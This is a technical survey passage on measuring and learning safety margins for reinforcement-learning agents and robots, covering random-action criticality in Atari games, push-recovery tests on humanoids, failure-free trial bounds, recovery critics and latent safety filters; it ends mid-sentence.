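Computing a viability kernel requires a model of how the world responds to every action, and engineers often lack one they trust. They can instead disturb the agent and see when it fails, for example by replacing some of its actions with random ones, starting it in an awkward state, or pushing it. These tests measure what the agent's own policy can survive, and the best possible policy may survive more.

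### Counting the random actions an agent can afford

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed measuring the safety margin as a number of random actions. An agent playing Pong can make a few random moves without losing the point if it keeps the ball near the centre of its paddle, but a single one may lose the point if the ball is near the paddle's edge. A longer paper by the same team, *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), added a second game, an analysis of the errors and a check on held-out data.

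The method starts from true criticality, the reward an agent can expect to lose if its next n actions are random:

c(t, n) = E[R if the agent follows its policy] − E[R if its next n actions are random]

R is the total discounted reward from time t onwards, and the agent returns to its policy after the last random action. Each random action is drawn uniformly from all available actions, so it sometimes matches the policy's action. The safety margin is the largest n for which the loss stays within a chosen tolerance for n and every smaller number of random actions.

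For example, suppose the policy for the toy spaceship in the previous section always uses full thrust, a crash gives a reward of -1, and there are no other rewards and no discounting. Criticality is then how much the random actions increase the chance of a crash.

| State | 1 random action | 2 random actions | 3 random actions | Margin at a tolerance of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 2 |
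| 2 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | unlimited |

True criticality is zero in the last row because the ship in state 4 will crash whatever it does, so random actions can't make the outcome worse. Criticality measures how much the next few actions matter, which is a great deal just inside the viability kernel and not at all outside it. An engineer who relied on true criticality alone would therefore judge a doomed ship to be the safest. The measure can also be misleadingly low when the agent's own policy is about to make a fatal mistake, because random actions are then no worse than the planned ones.

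Grushin and colleagues also considered measuring the spread of possible outcomes, but showed that this can rank situations wrongly. Suppose an agent has 21 actions, and its chosen one earns 100 while each of the others loses 100. A random action earns about 190 less than the chosen one on average. If the 21 actions instead earn −100, −90 and so on up to 100, a random action earns only 100 less than the best one on average, yet the variance is twice as large.

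### Estimating criticality in a simulator

To estimate true criticality at one moment, the tester does the following:

1. Run the agent up to time t and save the state of the simulator.
2. Let the agent continue with its own policy for h steps and add up the discounted reward.
3. Reload the saved state, make the next n actions random, return control to the policy, and add up the reward over the same h steps.
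4. Repeat step 3 until the average is precise enough, then subtract it from the result of step 2.

Grushin and colleagues repeated step 3 at least ten times, and until they were 95% confident that the average was within 0.2 reward units of the correct value. If single results have a standard deviation of one unit, this takes about 100 repetitions. The procedure must also return to the same moment each time, either by reloading it or by replaying the same actions in an environment without randomness, and neither is possible for a physical robot in a busy street.

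The horizon h determines how much of the later reward the test misses. If random actions change the expected reward by the same amount at every step, the missed share of the discounted total is γʰ, where γ is the discount factor. For a permitted error ε, the tester therefore needs

h = ⌈ln ε / ln γ⌉

steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. With γ = 0.99 and a 5% error, ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 is about 298.1, so h is 299. Grushin and colleagues allowed only 1%, which requires 459 steps.

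The assumption of a constant change is a weak point. If the only consequence of a mistake is a crash 500 steps later, a 459-step test misses it. A longer test would hardly help, because discounting reduces the penalty for that crash to less than 1% of its full size. The discounted safety value also gives little weight to failures that develop slowly.

### From a slow test to a fast margin

Running hundreds of simulated futures takes too long for an agent that must act now, so Grushin and colleagues use a proxy that the agent can compute immediately and that tends to rise with true criticality. The proxy is the gap between the agent's ratings of its best and worst actions. They adapted it from work by Lin, Hong and others on choosing the best moments to attack a game-playing agent.

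They then measured how the proxy relates to true criticality. For each combination of agent and game, they took one moment from each of 1,000 episodes. They chose half of these moments at random and spread the other half evenly across the proxy's range, because high values are rare. At each moment, they measured the loss from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. For each proxy value and number of actions, they estimated the loss that 95% of comparable moments would not exceed.

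These estimates give the margin. Suppose the tolerance is one point, and at the current proxy value the 95% figures for 1, 2, 4 and 8 random actions are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.8. The margin is then 4, the largest number tested whose figure is within the tolerance. The true margin might be as high as 7, because nobody tested 5, 6 or 7 random actions. Collecting the data for two games and two agents took about a week on one desktop computer, but afterwards a running agent only has to look up a number in a table.

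If the estimates are right, the loss on held-out data should exceed the 95% figure about 5% of the time. It did so 0% to 7% of the time, depending on the agent, the game and the number of actions. This is encouraging, but each check used only 200 moments. A rough calculation in the same paper allows for errors of 8 to 10 percentage points, because few moments contribute to the estimate at any one proxy value.

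Taking more random actions sometimes does less harm. One of the Pong agents often lost fewer points after 32 random moves than after 16. The disturbance affected its play for some time, so it could lose a second point after the random moves had stopped, and in some cases this was more likely after 16 moves than after 32. The definition therefore requires every smaller number of actions to be acceptable too.

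### What the margin caught in Beamrider

In Beamrider, an Atari game in which the player pilots a ship and shoots at enemies, the margin generally shrank before the agent lost its ship. Grushin and colleagues tested agents trained with two algorithms, A3C and APE-X. These are the average margins at a tolerance of one reward unit:

| Agent | Whole game | Four steps before losing the ship | One step before |
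|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 9.2 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| APE-X | 4.7 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

The A3C agent's margin was already well below normal four steps before failure. The APE-X agent's margin gave almost no warning until the last two steps, which would leave a human supervisor very little time.

Grushin and colleagues also considered a supervisor who watches only the 5% of moments with the smallest margins. Directly after these moments came 47% of the A3C agent's losses and 22% of APE-X's, so the supervisor would miss more than half of the losses for both agents. Watching a random 5% of moments would catch only about 5% of losses, so choosing moments by margin is roughly nine times better than chance for A3C and four times better for APE-X.

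They do not report a false-alarm rate, but most alarms are probably not followed immediately by a loss. In a game of 2,000 steps, an alarm that sounds on 5% of steps sounds 100 times. If the agent loses three ships, at most three of those alarms come directly before a loss. Some of the other 97 may mark delicate moments that the agent handled well, but the supervisor would still have to attend to them.

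The abstract suggests that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent roughly half of the A3C agent's losses. That figure looks more like an upper limit, because the ship may already be in an unrecoverable state one step before the loss, and even if it isn't, the supervisor has to know a better action and take it in time. The 2024 paper leaves for future work a study with human supervisors and tests of whether margins measured in a simulator hold in the real world.

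### Starting a pendulum from 80,979 states

A tester can also leave the agent's actions alone and vary its starting state to estimate the policy's region of attraction. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) did this for a motorised cart that balances a hinged rod by moving along a track. They trained one policy on a detailed model of their laboratory equipment and another on a simplified model that left out friction and treated the motion as linear.

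The researchers began with 5,000 starting states spread over a wide range of positions, angles and speeds, then sampled further and further out around those that had led to successful runs. This gave them 80,979 starting states. A run counted as a success if, after 40 simulated seconds, the rod was within 0.05 radians of upright and the cart had never moved more than 0.2 m from the centre of the track.

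| Policy trained on | Model used in the test | Starting states stabilised |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model | Simple model | 26,583 (33%) |
| Simple model | Laboratory model | 16,318 (20%) |
| Laboratory model | Laboratory model | 46,178 (57%) |

The policy trained on the simple model stabilised 39% fewer starting states when the test used the laboratory model. An engineer who tested it only in the simple model would have overestimated its margin. The percentages themselves mean little because Xu and Tran deliberately sampled around earlier successes. For example, 57% is not the share of all possible states from which that policy works. The comparison between policies is more useful because all three tests used the same starting states.

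The policy trained on the simple model had even more trouble on the real equipment than in the laboratory model, which is also a simulation. It failed in three of five physical runs, although nobody touched the rod. In one run the rod fell within 5 seconds, and in two others the cart ran off the track, after about 4 seconds and almost 30 seconds. In the other two runs it kept the rod up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook constantly. The policy trained on the laboratory model balanced the rod and recovered from taps that tilted it by up to about 14 degrees, although its training runs had ended whenever the tilt reached 0.2 radians (11.5 degrees).

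Before the physical runs, Xu and Tran compared the first policy's behavior in the two models from the same start. The paths looked similar, apart from slightly larger swings of the cart. Testing many starts made the difference much clearer.

Their analysis suggests that friction on the cart was a likely cause of the failures. Without a policy in control, the parameters missing from the simple model seemed to have little influence. Under the policy trained on the simple model, cart friction ranked fifth in influence among 12 parameters, compared with ninth under the other policy. A modelling error can therefore seem harmless until a policy is controlling the system.

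### Pushing walking robots

The usual test for walking robots is a push. The best measure of its size is impulse, which is force multiplied by duration, because a push of 150 newtons disturbs a robot about twice as much if it lasts 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1.

In *RecoverFormer*, Liu (2026) tested a learned policy on a simulated Unitree G1, a 35 kg humanoid robot 1.27 m tall. Each push to the torso lasted 0.1 seconds and came from one of eight directions. Liu counted the robot as recovered if it never tilted more than 45 degrees and was standing stably again within ten seconds. The third column of the table shows how much the push would change the speed of a free body of the same mass.

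| Force | Impulse | Change in speed | Recovery rate over 200 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 N | 5 N·s | 0.14 m/s | 100% |
| 100 N | 10 N·s | 0.29 m/s | 100% |
| 150 N | 15 N·s | 0.43 m/s | 85% |
| 200 N | 20 N·s | 0.57 m/s | 79% |
| 250 N | 25 N·s | 0.71 m/s | 68% |
| 300 N | 30 N·s | 0.86 m/s | 68% |

The margin depends on the recovery rate required, because there is no single force at which the robot begins to fall. Among the forces tested, the margin is 150 N if the robot must recover 80% of the time and 100 N if it must recover 95% of the time. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets the rate at 80% and reports the impulse at which the robot still recovers that often. Its training method raised this impulse by 16.7% over the best alternative tested, also on a simulated G1.

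Some of Liu's other results are hard to reconcile. The recovery rate at 150 N is 85% in the table above, but 93.5% for the normal condition in a second experiment. With 200 trials each, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. In the second experiment, adding 25% to the mass of the upper body reduced the rate to 75.5%, but combining the added mass with low friction and a control delay raised it to 99%. Liu attributes this to the policy getting more evidence about how its body now behaves when several things change at once. That is possible, but the finding that a combined disturbance is easier than one of its parts needs a separate replication before anyone relies on it.

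The same policy recovered from every push near walls, including those of 300 N, although Liu had trained it only on open floor. The policy may have learned to brace itself, as Liu argues, but a wall alone can also stop a robot from tilting past 45 degrees. Testing a policy that ignores the walls would help separate these explanations.

### What counts as recovery from a push

Studies of pushes often differ in what they count as recovery. *P-BFM* (2026) counts a robot as recovered from a 0.2-second push if it regains its intended heading and horizontal speed within three or five seconds. The paper warns that the resulting rate is not a general rate of recovery from falls. A robot that was off course before the push can also count as recovered if it gets back on course afterwards.

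*Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) reports a 93.4% success rate over 10,000 simulated trials in which the robot had to stand up from positions such as kneeling or lying on its back. In a separate push test, the robot braced itself with its hands at forces of 300 N or more. This counts as recovery only if the failure set excludes hand contact.

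The size of the push a robot can survive also depends on its direction. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) records more than 300 pushes to Bolt, a two-legged robot without flat feet, from all around its base. The robot generally withstood larger impulses from the back and sides than from the front. The paper divides each impulse by the robot's weight, which makes robots of different sizes easier to compare. It reports the largest impulse the robot survived in each direction. The smallest impulse that made it fall would be a safer measure, because a robot may survive one hard push by luck and fall after a softer one.

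Pushes are difficult to measure on real robots. *Reactive Humanoid Multi-Contact Using Learned Stability Models* (2026) could not measure the size of its pushes directly, so it estimated them from how quickly the robot's balance worsened. In one comparison, bracing with the hands shortened the average recovery from 384 to 316 milliseconds. This shows a benefit for pushes of the size tested, but not how much harder someone could push before the robot falls. Lee and colleagues also pushed a real G1 by hand, but present those trials only as a qualitative demonstration. The forces and recovery rates in Liu's table come entirely from simulation, and the cart and pendulum show how far a simulated margin can differ from a real one.

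### Training for a wider margin

Disturbance tests can also show whether a training method makes an agent less likely to fail when disturbed. *Viability of Future Actions* tested the bonus for random choices described in the previous section, whose weight is called the temperature. For each temperature, it trained 25 policies without disturbance, then ran each policy 100 times with random noise added to its actions.

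In one task, the agent controlled a pendulum that started upright, and it failed if the pendulum tilted by 90 degrees. The reward encouraged a tilt of 40 degrees, where the motor was too weak to hold the pendulum, so the agent had to choose between reward and safety. In the other task, the agent controlled a simulated one-legged robot that hopped forward. The table shows how often the agents avoided failure when the noise could reach half or all of the largest motor command.

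| Temperature | Pendulum, half | Pendulum, full | Hopper, half | Hopper, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 66% | 95% | 34% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 83% | 48% |

The gain is large, considering that the agents were not trained with this noise. The pendulum achieved it by staying closer to upright, so it earned less reward. The hopping robot learned a slower gait, and at high temperatures some policies stood still, which helps avoid falls but isn't what the designer wanted.

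A higher temperature doesn't always help. At 1.0, the hopping robots avoided failure in only 89% of runs even without noise, compared with 96% at 0.9. If the temperature rises while the penalty for failure stays the same, the reward for randomness can outweigh the penalty. Results varied widely between policies trained in the same way, so a single policy could do much better or worse than the average. The tests covered only noise in the actions, so they don't measure how well a policy copes with a slippery floor or a faulty sensor.

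### Random disturbance and deliberate search

Random tests can miss a rare but fatal sequence of actions. In state 1 of the spaceship, the margin at a tolerance of 0.2 was two random actions. If the ship falls twice in a row, however, it reaches state 4 and will crash, so its margin against the worst possible actions is only one. Random choices produce this sequence one time in nine, so a tester would soon find it. But if an agent has six actions and fails only after eight particular ones in a row, random choices produce that sequence about once in 1.7 million attempts.

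A test can also replace the agent's choices with the worst available actions instead of random ones. Grushin and colleagues decided against using the agent's own policy to identify the worst action. A policy that ranks the best action incorrectly may also rank the worst one incorrectly, and the test would then make the situation look safer than it is. Random actions avoid this problem because they don't depend on the policy's rankings. Searching for the worst action by simulating the outcomes also avoids it, but takes more computation.

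Researchers have tried to make this search efficient. Adaptive stress testing, first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, treats the disturbances as actions of a second agent and uses reinforcement learning to find a likely sequence of them that ends in failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) addressed the case where a well-trained agent fails too rarely to guide the search. They used the failures of weaker versions of the agent to learn which conditions caused failure, then tested the final agent under similar conditions.

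Later work often runs the search during training, with an adversary choosing disturbances while the agent learns to withstand them. *Viability of Future Actions* notes that this can protect against the worst case, but requires specialised algorithms and training a second learner. Rewarding randomness works with standard software but gives no worst-case guarantee.

A successful search proves that the agent can fail. If the smallest push found to topple a robot is 12 N·s, the robot's worst-case margin is at most 12 N·s. If the search finds no such push, the margin could still be small, because the search may have missed one. The search also doesn't show how often a failure would happen in use, which matters when an engineer has to choose between preventing a rare, severe failure and a common, minor one.

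An engineer can combine the two methods if they know how common the dangerous conditions are. Suppose a delivery robot fails only on ice, it meets ice on one trip in 10,000, and a targeted test shows that it falls on 20% of icy trips. Its failure rate is then 0.2 × 0.0001, or 2 in 100,000 trips. A test of 1,000 random trips would have a 98% chance of finding no failures. The calculation leaves out any cause of failure that the search missed.

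### What a test without failures can prove

Suppose an agent passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the test at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The failure rate could therefore still be about 0.3%. For any large number of trials N without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/N.

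| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

Liu's humanoid recovered from all 200 pushes of 100 N, but its failure rate under those conditions could still be as high as 1.5%. Even a 0.3% failure rate can be too high for an agent that faces the same risk many times. At that rate, a robot that people bump into ten times a day would fall about 11 times a year.

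The trials also have to be independent. In a simulator with no randomness, running the same push 1,000 times gives no more information than running it once. Trials can also be dependent in a less obvious way, by sharing a cause of failure. In the pendulum experiment, 25 policies with 100 runs each make 2,500 trials. If no trial failed, the failure rate for those 25 policies would probably be very low. But an engineer who uses the same method to train a new policy has only 25 independent examples of what training produces. As many as 11% of newly trained policies could still be bad.

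If an agent fails and its designers correct it, the earlier successes no longer count towards the bound, because they came from a different policy. The corrected agent needs new trials rather than a rerun of the old ones, since the designers may have fixed only the cases they had seen.

The bound applies only to the kinds of disturbance in the test, in the proportions in which they occurred. A robot that survives 1,000 random pushes on a dry floor has a failure rate below about 0.3% for such pushes there. It could still fall more often on a wet floor, and more trials on the dry floor would not rule that out.

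## Learning the margin from recorded failures

A robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets has no equation for how the sweets will move, and its cameras do not show the inside of the bag. So an engineer cannot compute a viability kernel for this task, but can record many attempts, mark those that ended in a spill, and train a neural network to predict from the images whether a spill is coming.

### A critic that predicts failure

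Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, gave an agent two policies. The task policy pursues the reward and ignores safety, while the recovery policy tries only to reduce the risk of failure. A third network, the safety critic, estimates the risk Q of taking action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = C(s) + (1 − C(s)) γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

C(s) is 1 if the state is a failure and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. At each step the task policy proposes an action. If the action's estimated risk exceeds a threshold, the agent takes the recovery policy's action instead. The critic estimates the risk for the two policies working together, so a better recovery policy lowers that risk.

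With γ = 1, Q is the probability that the agent ever fails. With a smaller γ, the critic reacts late to distant failures, as the discounted safety value does. At γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3, the recovery policy takes over only in the last 11 steps before a crash that is certain to happen.

The critic needs examples of failures to learn to predict them. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore trained the critic and the recovery policy on recorded failures before the agent began to explore. They suggest that a person can stage failures gently, for example by tipping a glass over instead of knocking it off the table. In a simulated task where a robot had to lift one block without toppling others, they supplied 20,000 recorded steps, but 1,000 were enough for good performance. Skipping this pretraining hurt performance far more than freezing the critic and the recovery policy afterwards.

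The task policy also has to learn what happens when the recovery policy overrules it. The agent therefore stores each outcome as if the task policy's proposed action had caused it. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task, because the task policy could keep proposing the same blocked action and never learn that it made no progress.

Two versions of *Recovery RL* report different gains over the next best method in how efficiently the agent trades failures for successes. The preprint reports gains of 2 to 80 times in simulation and 12 times on a surgical robot, while the abstract of another version reports 2 to 20 times and 3 times, respectively. The preprint calculates this efficiency as the number of successes divided by the number of failures, after adding one to each. This ratio changes a lot when failures are rare, so the direction of the result is more informative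 than the size of the gain. For example, an agent with 100 successes scores 50.5 if it fails once and 20.2 if it fails four times.

*Agile But Safe* (2024) applied the same division of labour to a four-legged robot that runs among obstacles. A network predicts whether the fast running policy will fail. Positive values mean failure, the opposite of the convention used here. The recovery policy takes over when the prediction reaches −0.05, rather than at zero, to allow for errors in the network. The robot then searches the forward, sideways and turning speeds that the network rates as safe for those that bring it closest to its goal. The recovery policy tries to reach those speeds as fast as possible, and it may brake by putting the robot's knees on the ground, which the running policy must avoid.

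The network also needed a failure signal that changed gradually. When the researchers trained it on an abrupt one, it missed collisions at the sides of obstacles. A learned margin can therefore depend on how the designer encodes failure in the training signal, even if the failure set stays almost the same.

### How a latent safety filter works

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, estimate the safety value function from camera images. Their method has four steps:

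1. **Train a world model.** One part, the encoder, compresses camera images and joint positions into a latent state z. Another part predicts the next latent state from the present one and an action.
2. **Train a failure classifier.** People or a simulator label recorded observations as safe or failed. A small network learns to give positive scores to the latent states of safe observations and negative scores to those of failures.
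3. **Learn the safety value function.** The classifier's score serves as the margin function in the discounted safety Bellman equation. Reinforcement learning then estimates the value on futures that the world model imagines, and trains a safety policy that tries to keep it high.
4. **Filter the actions.** Before each action, the world model predicts the latent state that would follow. If the value there is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise it carries out the safety policy's action.

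The third step turns a detector of present failures into an estimate of the margin. The classifier can recognise sweets on the table, but the value function is needed to identify when a spill has become unavoidable. The robot can practise avoiding failure thousands of times inside the world model without any more real spills. Each imagined future starts from a recorded observation, and in one experiment lasts only 25 steps, to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the model's training data.

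The world model may predict several possible next states. Nakamura and colleagues average the values of these states, which can make a rare bad outcome hard to detect when most outcomes are good. They mention using the worst value among several samples as a more cautious alternative.

The design has spread quickly. *When World Models Lie* (2026) starts from the same classifier, value function and threshold. Other researchers have changed the final step, because a filter that waits until the last moment and then overrides the task policy completely can make a robot move abruptly. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes newer filters that change the task policy's action only as much as safety requires, with a setting for how strongly they intervene near the boundary.

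### Tests with a car, blocks and a bag of Skittles

Nakamura and colleagues began with a problem whose answer they could compute exactly. A simulated car drives at 1 m/s and must steer to avoid a circular obstacle. They trained the world model on 2,000 recorded drives with random steering and compared the filter's classifications with a grid calculation. They trained a second value function with the same algorithm, but gave it the car's exact position and heading and the true dynamics.

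The image-based filter misclassified 1.4% of the doomed states as safe, compared with 5% for the version with exact information. It also misclassified 2.7% of the recoverable states as doomed, compared with 1%. These percentages are calculated from the published table. From 250 starting states where the grid calculation showed that a collision was avoidable, the image-based safety policy avoided it 240 times and the one with exact information 246 times. Losing the exact state therefore made little difference here, but a car with three state variables and thousands of random drives is an easy case.

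In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. The task policy was trained with DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains a policy inside a world model, and its reward already penalized toppling blocks. Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with SQRL, a baseline from the Recovery RL work that uses the same kind of critic as Recovery RL. The table shows the results from 50 starting positions.

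| Method | Lifted safely | Toppled a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The arm toppled blocks in 10 runs with the latent filter and in 11 with the stricter version of SQRL, so the two were about equally safe, but SQRL achieved this mostly by preventing the arm from doing its task. With the looser version of SQRL, the arm toppled blocks in 14 runs, and the difference from the latent filter's 10 could easily be chance. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that their filter is less sensitive to its settings, but they compared two thresholds for SQRL with only one for the latent filter.

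In one recorded sequence, the arm hits the red blocks, which have fallen over by step 28. The classifier reports a failure only then, while the value function turns negative at step 14, when the blocks begin to tip. If the value function is right, an alarm at step 14 is already too late to save the blocks, and the filter has to act earlier. This is one reason to set the threshold above zero. In this task it was 0.4.

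The third test used a real arm and an open bag of Skittles, with any spilled sweet counting as a failure. The training data were 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of lifts that spilled sweets. The researchers labelled the visible failures by hand, then tested the filter on two task policies. They had trained the weaker policy to lift a bag by its closed end after secretly sealing the opening, so it had learned a movement that spills an open bag.

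The weaker policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, it spilled only one Skittle. If the filter had no effect, a gap this large in either direction would appear only about 3% of the time, so the improvement is probably real, although its size is uncertain. The stronger policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs without the filter and one in 15 runs with it, so the filter did not make its results worse.

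The same filter worked with a human operator. It stopped a sharp pull on the closed end of the bag, slowed a side-to-side movement, and did not change a safe grasp. The filter evaluates proposed actions regardless of their source, so an engineer can replace the task policy without retraining it. But a new kind of failure requires a new value function. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) works towards filters that take language as an input, which could make such changes easier.

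### What the latent state leaves out

A filter can distinguish two situations only if their latent states differ. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can share a latent state. Suppose the encoder discards the detail that shows whether a bag is open. The filter must then either block harmless lifts of closed bags or allow dangerous lifts of open ones. Training the value function further cannot help, because the latent state doesn't contain that detail.

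Researchers can reduce this problem by changing when they add the safety labels. The simplest option is to train a classifier on top of a finished world model, but this cannot restore lost details. They can instead include the labels when they train the world model, so that the latent state also has to predict safety, or train a separate encoder on the labels and place it beside the unchanged world model. Nakamura and colleagues trained the classifier together with the world model for the car and the blocks, and after the world model for the Skittles.

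The filter is also limited by the world model's training data. In one variant of the car experiment, the recorded drives contained no right turns, so the filter classified states as unrecoverable if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. This error was cautious because the missing data concerned a way to escape. When the data lack examples of a way to fail, the filter instead treats unrecoverable states as safe. For example, a world model trained without recordings of a bag tearing cannot predict a tear, so the filter does not intervene to prevent one.

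### TAIL-Safe: three scores and a digital twin

Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, avoid the world model altogether. They monitor policies that have learned from human demonstrations to pick up sweets or place an object in a bowl. Their margin function combines three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Visibility** falls as the object moves from the centre of the camera image towards the edge.
- **Recognisability** falls as the policy's internal description of the image moves away from those it produced during the demonstrations.
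- **Graspability** measures how closely the gripper's position and angle match a known good grasp.

A plain average of the scores does not work because the gripper always hides the object just before it closes. A small network called WeightNet therefore changes the weights during the task, giving more weight to visibility during the approach and to graspability near contact. It then subtracts a learned threshold, so a positive result means the task is still on course. The monitor classified all 152 successful runs as safe with WeightNet, but none of them with equal weights. With WeightNet, it also identified 116 of 118 failed runs. WeightNet's training set contains the same numbers of successes and failures as these 270 runs, so the results may have been measured on its training data.

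To collect failures without damaging the robot, Ahmed and Begum built a digital twin, a simulated copy of the scene, from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. They moved objects by up to 5 cm, turned them by up to 30 degrees, added noise to the actions, and pushed some runs towards the boundary of the safe region. They collected about 500 runs per task, and about 40% failed.

The next step is to label every moment of every run. The label is 1 at the end of a successful run and −1 at the end of a failed one. Working backwards, each earlier label is

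yₜ = min{ h(sₜ, aₜ), γ yₜ₊₁ },

where h is the combined score. A neural network learns to predict these labels from the state and the proposed action. When the predicted value Q is negative, the robot does not execute the action. It adjusts it in small steps in the direction that raises Q most steeply, until Q is positive or ten steps have passed.

This search works only if Q rises towards safer actions. With ordinary training, Q was almost flat in the unsafe region. Ahmed and Begum first limited how sharply Q could change, which makes its slope less erratic. They then added a training term that makes Q peak around actions from successful runs. The ablation added these parts one at a time, starting from 200 unsafe states.

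| Version | Recovery rate | Average steps of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20% | 170 |
| With the limit on sharp changes | 35% | 67 |
| With the hill as well | 100% | 2 |

On the real robot, the disturbed policies alone succeeded in 25% of runs on one task and 20% on the other. With TAIL-Safe, they succeeded in all 50 runs on each. (The 25% cannot be exact, since a quarter of 50 runs is 12.5.) Fifty successes in 50 runs are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%. Ahmed and Begum claim this assurance only when objects are within ±5 cm and ±30 degrees of their usual position and the lighting leaves them visible. The twin somewhat overestimated success, predicting it for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality.

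It is less clear how early the monitor warns. Ahmed and Begum give a lead time of 410 milliseconds in their main text but 23 milliseconds in an appendix. The robot makes 20 decisions per second, so 410 milliseconds leaves time for about eight corrections, while 23 milliseconds is too short for even one.

### A value for one policy

Ahmed and Begum interpret a positive Q as a sign that some sequence of actions can complete the task safely, but their appendix shows that they calculate Q for one fixed policy. The equation uses the action that this policy would take next and doesn't search for the best one.

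The two readings agree only for positive values, because if the policy succeeds from a state, its own actions are a safe sequence. In a failed run, the minimum carries the label −1 backwards, so every earlier moment also gets a negative label, including the start of the run, where a better policy might have had plenty of time to correct the mistake. A negative Q therefore means that this policy is likely to fail, though other actions might still succeed.

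The recovery results confirm that a negative value does not necessarily mark an unrecoverable state. The robot recovered from many of these states when its actions were adjusted, so those states lay inside the viability kernel. TAIL-Safe therefore estimates something closer to the policy's region of attraction, which an engineer has to estimate again after changing the policy. The latent safety filter instead searches for the best actions, though only among the futures its world model can predict.

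*To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) describes a related method that uses no recorded failures. It builds a safe region from visibility and recognisability alone, using demonstrations and computer-generated views of the scene. The paper's "execution guarantee" means that the policy reaches its own best success rate, not that it always succeeds. In uncluttered tests on a real robot, recovery towards this region raised success from between 55% and 70% to about 85%. About 15% of attempts still failed, which suggests that a robot can see and recognise an object and still fail to pick it up.

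### A guarantee that needs a backup controller

None of these image-based methods comes with a proof that the robot will stay safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* provides a probabilistic safety guarantee, but requires much more prior knowledge. The engineer must supply limits on the state, such as a maximum tilt, and a simple backup controller, and must know a region in which this controller can keep the system indefinitely.

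The agent does not know how the system moves, so it learns this from experience with Gaussian processes, statistical models that give a range of uncertainty with every prediction. The range is wide where the agent has little data, so it covers epistemic uncertainty as well as random disturbances. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took that action and then used the backup controller for the rest of N steps. The agent may proceed only if the whole range of predicted states stays within the limits and ends inside the known safe region. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

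The guarantee is calculated by adding up the risk allowed at each step. In a test with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the shield allowed a risk of 0.0001 per step for 1,000 steps, so the total risk is at most 10% and the guaranteed probability of staying safe is at least 90%. The proof assumes that the Gaussian processes' uncertainty estimates are accurate and that a bell-shaped distribution describes the predictions well enough. Early in training the uncertainty estimates were not always accurate, and the agent sometimes broke the limits.

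By the end of training, the shielded agent had no violations in any of the five training runs on each of ten simulated tasks. In one obstacle course, it was always safe but earned an average reward of 22.9, compared with 34.2 for an unshielded method that was never safe. On Hopper, however, the shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller kept the robot upright and the learned policy never acted. This happened because the known safe region was too small to allow anything else, and the shield's margin therefore reflected the backup controller more than the robot.

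### Where the failures come from

Apart from the shield and the method without recorded failures, all these monitors learn from failures that somebody had to produce.

| Method | Failures used for training | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | staged violations of the safety rules | further trial and error |
| Nakamura and colleagues, Skittles | 150 recordings of spills | hand-labelled images |
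| Ahmed and Begum | about 200 simulated failures per task | a digital twin and 45 demonstrations |
| Shield with Gaussian processes | none in advance | written limits and a backup controller |

Each source of recorded failures has a weakness. People can stage gentle failures, but a glass that tips slowly shows little about one that a fast-moving arm hits. A simulator can produce violent failures safely, but only those its physics allows. Random movements cover many situations but may rarely come close to the boundary, where examples would help the monitor most. Ahmed and Begum address this by deliberately pushing towards the boundary, though the direction they choose depends on what the monitor has already learned.

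The share of failures in the training data also differs from the share in use. TAIL-Safe's monitor wrongly flags 1.58% of safe states and misses 0.84% of unsafe ones. If only 1% of the states a robot meets in ordinary work were unsafe, then out of 10,000 states the monitor would correctly flag 99 of the 100 unsafe ones and wrongly flag about 156 safe ones, so about six in ten alarms would be false. With the 40% share of failures in its training runs, almost every alarm would be correct.

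### A sign without a unit

The latent safety filter's classifier learns by minimising

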